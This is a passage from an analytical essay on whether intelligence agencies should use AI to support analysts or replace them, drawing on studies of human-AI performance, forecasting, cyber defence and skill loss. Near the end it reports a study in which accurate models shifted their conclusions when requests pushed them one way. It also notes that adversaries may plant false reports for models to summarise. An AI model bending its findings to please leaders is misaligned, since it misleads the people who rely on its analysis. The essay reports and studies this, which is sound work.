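| With the software closed, can the person explain what the main conclusion rests on, how likely it is and what would change it? | The person has lost the judgment |
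| When the person objects, does the product change or stop? | The person has lost the authority |
| Can the person reach the original material and test what the software left out? | Someone else now decides what counts as evidence |
| Do the hours available cover the checking as well as the thinking? | The judgment will go when work gets busy |
| If the product is wrong, could the person who takes the blame have prevented it? | The name is there to absorb blame |

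People would sometimes fail these questions even without AI, since some analysts signed papers they hardly understood long before 2026. The inspector should therefore ask the same questions about work done before the software arrived and compare the answers. An analyst may also rarely object because the software is excellent, which the inspector can check by planting errors.

The test covers one role at a time, so it would not detect dismissals. If four analysts replaced ten, each of the four roles might still pass every question. An agency that has promised not to replace workers also has to publish how many people do the work and how many products each of them signs. It can defend cutting six posts to save money, but it shouldn't describe the cut as support for the people who held them.

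Not every role that AI takes over still needs a person. If software routes routine memos correctly, paying someone to confirm each one adds nothing, and the person who runs the software can answer for its mistakes. The worst choice is to keep requiring a person's signature when that person no longer exercises any judgment. A linguist who signs 500 machine translations in an eight-hour shift has less than a minute for each. It would be better for the agency to label the translations as machine-made, send them out, and have the linguist check only the 20 that someone is about to act on, which allows 24 minutes for each.

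## Whether supporting people works better than replacing them

A linguist who checks 20 important translations is useful only if the checks make the translations better. Officials who promise that AI will support workers instead of replacing them usually assume that people improve the work. Officials also have other reasons to keep workers: workers have skills an agency needs when software fails, make different mistakes from a machine, can refuse an unlawful order, and need to earn a living. Researchers have tested whether people improve the work far more than they have tested the other reasons, and the results support this assumption less than one might expect.

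### Better than the person, or better than both

In a hypothetical example, an analyst working alone correctly identifies the vehicle in 70 of 100 satellite images, and software alone gets 85 right. When the analyst sees the software's answers and makes the final choice, the score is 80. That is a gain of ten points over the analyst alone but a loss of five compared with the software alone, and a manager could accurately report either. Researchers speak of "synergy" only when the combination beats both the person and the software working alone.

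The loss can occur even if the analyst has fairly good judgment. If the analyst corrects 5 of the software's 15 mistakes but overturns 10 of its 85 right answers, the number of right answers falls from 85 to 80. This analyst is nearly three times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one (33 per cent against 12). But because right answers outnumber wrong ones by almost six to one, the analyst would have to be almost six times as likely to overturn a wrong one to break even. If the software were right 99 per cent of the time, the analyst would have to be 99 times as likely.

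A lower score can still be worth accepting if the mistakes corrected are more serious than the ones introduced. In one of the five corrected mistakes, the software might have misidentified a school bus as a missile launcher, while the ten wrongly overturned answers might only have led someone to take a second look.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. An effect size here is the difference between two average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Compared with the better of the two, the combinations scored 0.27 lower when people had to choose among fixed options, as in classifying an image, and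 0.19 higher when people had to create something, such as a text. The gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be chance.

Whether the people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. When the people did, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others, who used the same design for different tasks.

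| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

One proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. If so, an agency gains most from combining people with AI while its people are still better at the task, and loses from combining them once the AI is better.

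People in the experiments may have had too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and finds that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions had been right. Combinations of people and AI did somewhat better when participants got this feedback. Explanations from the AI were associated with synergy when people also got feedback, and with losses when they did not. The evidence is tentative, and intelligence agencies would find it hard to act on because feedback may come late or not at all. For example, an analyst who judges that a foreign leader is bluffing may wait a year to find out whether that was right, and a targeting officer may never learn who was in a building that was hit.

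Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October for generative AI only, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 cases where experimenters had also tested AI alone, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results were better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, but the division may not have caused the improvement. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so the data probably contain some errors. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, which usually lag behind the newest models, but it shows no sign that better models have eliminated the shortfall.

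### Forecasters and financial analysts

Agencies rarely publish tests of their analysts, so the nearest substitute is public forecasting, which also involves estimating the chances of events from incomplete evidence. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

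The claim of parity has weaknesses. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' work, but the institute also lists the old baseline as a caveat. For some questions, the test also gives forecasters the current prediction-market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten that price. A system can look skilled on these questions by copying a good price, but it would have no price to copy when judging whether a secret source is lying. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* adds that experts still consider AI worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. Ministers often need answers to such questions, for example how sanctions would change the chance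 of an attack.

People who forecast with AI do not always forecast better than the AI alone. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a pilot with 77 students and other adults in Berkeley, some of whom had access to a language model. She scored them by the average squared gap between their stated probabilities and the outcomes, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering "50 per cent" scores 25.

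| Forecasters | Number | Error score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |

Across all 42 people who used AI, the average error was about 13.6, only slightly lower than for people without it and far higher than for AI alone. The nine who argued with the model did best of all, and they scored unusually high on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's perspectives. An agency could look for these traits when it hires, but nine people are too few to base a policy on.

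The nine who checked their own guesses did worse than if they had answered "50 per cent" every time. This is some evidence against having officers record a judgment before they see the software's score, as a remedy for automation bias. But the people in Ming's pilot chose their own way of working, and used the model more to confirm their views than to challenge them. Recording a first judgment is safer if someone else examines the cases where the officer and the software disagree.

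In their draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models, managers and investors to rank 30 crowdfunding projects by how much money they would raise. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, and the best person's had 0.45. Combining the two gave 0.67, a real-world counterpart of the 80 per cent in the invented example. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a person added as a final filter makes a good forecast worse. Their test merged finished rankings, so it does not rule out gains from people and models working together. The people and models also all had the same short summaries, whereas an intelligence analyst may know something about a source that nobody has written down.

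*Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) provides some evidence from real offices. It studied financial analysts after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform in 2023. Analysts who adopted the platform drew on 40 per cent more sources, but their forecast errors rose by 59 per cent, especially when their workload was heavy. In this case, people with AI did worse than people without it. The tool is old by now, but the problem is familiar in intelligence, where analysts already have more reports than they can weigh.

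*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) describes an experiment in which teams of researchers checked published social science findings by trying to reproduce them. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than teams that let it lead, but no better than teams without AI.

### Cyber defence

Microsoft sells an agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report into malicious and harmless ones. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested it for the company on 167 professional security analysts. Analysts using the product see only the emails that the agent considers malicious. On that basis, Bono calculated that they found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without the agent, or about three times as many if the agent was less accurate and attacks were more common. About 83 per cent of the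 gain came from sparing analysts the emails that the agent had cleared, which were most of the queue, so the agent helped mainly by replacing analysts on that part of the work.

The agent made no mistakes on the test emails, so Bono made up some wrong verdicts. Analysts who saw a verdict wrongly clearing a malicious email missed the attack 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for analysts without the agent. Bono concludes that there is little benefit in having analysts look at cleared emails, which may be true for an ordinary company. But the analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54 per cent of these attacks, and nobody would catch any in the product's normal arrangement. An intelligence agency whose enemy needs only one email to succeed could send analysts a sample of cleared emails without telling them the verdict.

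Human review can also make detection worse when people check every alarm. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulates software that detects 98.4 per cent of attacks and analysts who are right 90 per cent of the time. When analysts go from reviewing about an eighth of the alerts to reviewing all of them, false alarms fall from 12.6 to 0.7 per cent, but detection also falls from 97.1 to 88.5 per cent. The drop in detection follows from the assumptions, since 90 per cent of 98.4 is about 88.5. A reviewer who can only dismiss alarms cannot find attacks the software missed. Review is still worthwhile if each false alarm would shut down a hospital's network, but not if it would only make someone change a password.

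In a 24-hour university hacking contest, an autonomous agent scored enough points for second place using $96 of computing. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, found that students' vague instructions often held their AI assistants back more than the model's reasoning did. Most of the participants were undergraduates, and experienced teams might do better. Contest puzzles are also fixed and have known answers, whereas people defending a live network face an opponent who reacts. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concludes that the evidence does not yet support leaving security-critical decisions to AI alone.

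### Skills, and where experts come from

Experiments that last a few hours cannot show what years of reliance on AI do to people. The best-known field evidence comes from medicine. According to The Hospitalist, four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. They then randomly assigned patients to examinations with or without it. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues compared the examinations done without AI before and after the change. According to Becker's ASC's *AI use in colonoscopy may reduce clinician skills*, the 19 experienced doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the centres adopted AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

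Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk suspects the doctors had come to rely on the software too much. The study cannot prove this, since the later patients may have been healthier or the doctors busier. The random assignment does not rule out either possibility, because the comparison is between different periods.

The finding is most relevant to people who search images or screens for rare signs many times a day, such as imagery analysts, radar operators and crews who monitor computer networks. It applies less to an analyst who spends three weeks assessing a foreign economy. That analyst might lose the ability to frame a question or notice what a draft leaves out, but there seems to be no comparable public study of this.

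Losing a skill does little harm if the software always works and nobody has to check it. Suppose AI adds eight points to an operator's score when it is available, but relying on it lowers the score by six points when it is not. The operator still gains on average unless the software is unavailable more than 57 per cent of the time. That average might be good enough for a hospital, but it shouldn't be for an army, because an enemy will try to cause the outage in the first hours of an attack, when mistakes do the most harm.

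Regular practice without AI would preserve some skill, but people may resent it. Ming gave a separate group of 30 people a weak model that asked them questions and withheld answers. In this group, 30 per cent ended up reasoning with the model, compared with 21 per cent in the main group. But the people who would otherwise have copied an answer forecast no better than people without AI, and users rated their satisfaction at 1 or 2 out of 10.

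An agency can also lose expertise by failing to train new experts. Junior analysts learn by searching for material, writing poor drafts and having them corrected, and software does much of this work cheaply. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report by the American think tank SCSP and an Australian partner, urged managers to automate parts of the analytic process. It cited the review of drafts as a stage with a lot of human redundancy. But senior analysts also train junior ones during that review, by explaining why a conclusion does not follow from the evidence.

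The effects of cutting junior posts take years to appear. If an office has 60 senior analysts who each stay for 12 years, it must replace five a year. If one recruit in three lasts the eight years it takes to become senior, the office has to hire 15 people a year. If managers cut hiring to six a year because software does the junior work, they will see no shortage of senior staff for eight years. After that, only two people a year will qualify, and the number of senior staff will fall towards 24.

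More hopefully, AI may make junior staff useful sooner. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. Junior employees with AI matched the output of experienced teams, according to a summary by AI Native Landscape. That is a reason to keep hiring junior staff, but it doesn't show that they had learned what the experienced staff knew. An agency would find that out only when the software was wrong and a junior employee had to notice. Agencies could also train people on old cases with known outcomes, which would provide the feedback that most experiments lacked. They would have to pay for this as training, because the work junior staff do would no longer justify their posts.

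### When an adversary attacks the software

An enemy can jam a link, destroy a data centre, build decoys or plant false reports for a model to summarise. People add protection if they make different mistakes from the software. In the invented example, suppose that each image shows either a tank or a lorry, and that the analyst's mistakes are independent of the software's. If both answer separately, they disagree on 36 of the 100 images. Somebody can then re-examine those 36, which leaves only four or five images that both got wrong.

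Tang and colleagues found some evidence that people and software fail differently. Some of the contest's puzzles were hard for the agents but manageable for people, especially those that required a lot of interaction with a live system, and others were the reverse. But people can also be deceived. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" safeguard in its field. It cites a test in which ten experts accepted fabricated threat reports as often as real ones.

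The benefit also shrinks if people look at the software's answer first, as the analysts in Microsoft's trial did. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a related danger for forecasters who each privately consult the same AI. Ten analysts who do this may appear to confirm one another when they are all repeating one source.

A second model could provide the second opinion more cheaply than a person, but it might not be very independent. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, and that the best groups combine accurate models with different errors. Analysts who train and work together have correlated opinions too. An agency should therefore measure how often its people and its models are wrong about the same cases before paying for either as a safeguard.

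If an attack disables the software, having enough people to do the work matters more than having a different opinion. Two analysts who replaced ten cannot write as many papers without the software. Keeping all ten would give up most of the savings, so agencies have to choose which functions must survive an outage. Some fallbacks need little training or equipment. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. Officers need only a few hours of lessons and a sextant for that. A fallback for sifting a million intercepts a day would have to do much less than the software it replaced.

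### People who can refuse

A leader who wants an army to fire on peaceful demonstrators, or an intelligence agency to spy on a political rival, needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse or report the order. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between soldiers and villagers, helped some of the villagers escape and reported the killings. In 2004 the military policeman Joseph Darby gave investigators photographs of guards abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. This safeguard is unreliable, since many others in both places took part or kept quiet, but it would not have existed if the work had been done by software that followed every order.

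The number of people involved matters for exposing abuse in a way that it doesn't for accuracy. If an unlawful operation needs 100 people, and each has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one will is 87 per cent. If software reduces the 100 people to five, the chance falls to 10 per cent. The true difference may be smaller, because people influence one another and a leader can choose loyal ones. A hundred people who know a legitimate secret are also more likely than five to include a spy or a careless talker, so agencies have good reason to limit how many people know.

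An AI model could also be trained to refuse unlawful orders, and it could report every suspicious order to an inspector without the career risk a human employee might face. But whoever controls the model can remove these safeguards from every copy at once. They can restrain an agency's leaders only if someone outside the leaders' control can keep them in place.

A related worry is that software might give leaders the conclusions they want. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on invented data with known right answers. The models that were most accurate under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change their conclusions when the request pushed them in one direction. Human analysts also give in to pressure, but the test did not compare them with the models. An agency that picks its model by accuracy alone may pick one that is easily swayed, so it should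 also test how the model responds to leading questions.

Workers can refuse to take part in something only if they understand what it is. A linguist who sees one sentence at a time does not know whether the speaker is a terrorist or an opposition politician, and an officer who approves a score knows little more. For staff to act as a check, some of them have to see who the targets are and why their superiors chose them, and the law has to protect them if they object.

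### Pay, purpose and a say

Workers have reasons to resist replacement whether or not it would harm the mission. A 55-year-old translator who loses her job loses her income and perhaps her pension plans, even if the software translates better than she did. Those who stay may spend their days correcting a machine's drafts in a job they chose for its purpose. At the forecasting company FutureSearch, the in-house superforecaster Tom Liptay knows "he's not secure in his job" in the medium term, according to his colleague Dan Schwarz in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

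Workers in national security also have less say at work than most people. US law bars members of the armed forces from bargaining through a union, and it denies CIA and NSA staff the bargaining rights that most federal employees have. As a result, managers hear fewer objections before they introduce a new system.

Workers' interests justify notice, retraining, consultation and decent terms for people who leave, but not keeping a less accurate process when other people's lives depend on the result. Replacement can also serve those interests, since few soldiers want to clear mines by hand. Paying to retrain someone often helps them more than inventing an approval step to keep them employed.

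### When replacement is the better choice

Replacing people is easiest to justify in bomb disposal. If a robot can disarm the device, sending a person as well puts them in danger for little benefit. Replacing the drivers of supply lorries on a mined road makes sense for the same reason, provided that the vehicles can respond safely when somebody steps in front of them.

Speed and cost are strong arguments for automation in office work as well. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a skilled forecaster who has worked with the AI company Preseen, estimates that a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. An agency that insists on doing such research by hand will leave many questions unanswered, and if a minister misses a warning as a result, having a person responsible for the research does not make the minister any safer.

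People are also inconsistent. The three trained investors in Csaszar and colleagues' tournament had the same information, but their rankings varied from almost useless to fairly good (correlations of 0.04 to 0.45). A model can be biased too, but testers can check it for bias by giving it the same case a thousand times and changing only the person's nationality, which wouldn't work with an official who remembers the previous file.

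Replacing people with AI is easiest to defend when mistakes show up quickly, somebody can reverse them, and the system gives nobody much power over others. Sorting routine mail meets these conditions, but choosing whom to put under surveillance does not, even if software makes fewer mistakes. Victims of secret surveillance seldom find out, so they cannot complain.

### If the software were much better

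Most arguments about performance hold only until the software improves. If the image software reached 99 per cent accuracy and the analyst stayed at 70, an analyst who checked every image would almost certainly make the results worse. Keeping people for their accuracy makes sense only for tasks, or parts of tasks, where they can still catch the software's mistakes without changing many of its right answers to wrong ones. Agencies will have to keep testing which tasks those are, because tests from two years ago were run on weaker models than today's.

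Skill and resilience would remain reasons to keep people for longer, because an enemy will design decoys that no test included. Better software may resist more of these decoys, and spare data centres may protect against outages. A second, independent system could eventually be a better backup than people who rarely practise. Until someone demonstrates this under attack, agencies need trained people in the functions they cannot do without, and enough junior posts to train their successors.

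Better software would make workers' ability to refuse more important, because a leader could do more with fewer people. Workers would still need an income and a say in how their jobs changed, though these needs don't entitle them to keep a particular task. Someone would still have to decide what the software is for. An agency that accepted this would stop asking analysts to approve images one by one, and would put some of them where they could see how its leaders were using the whole system and could stop it.
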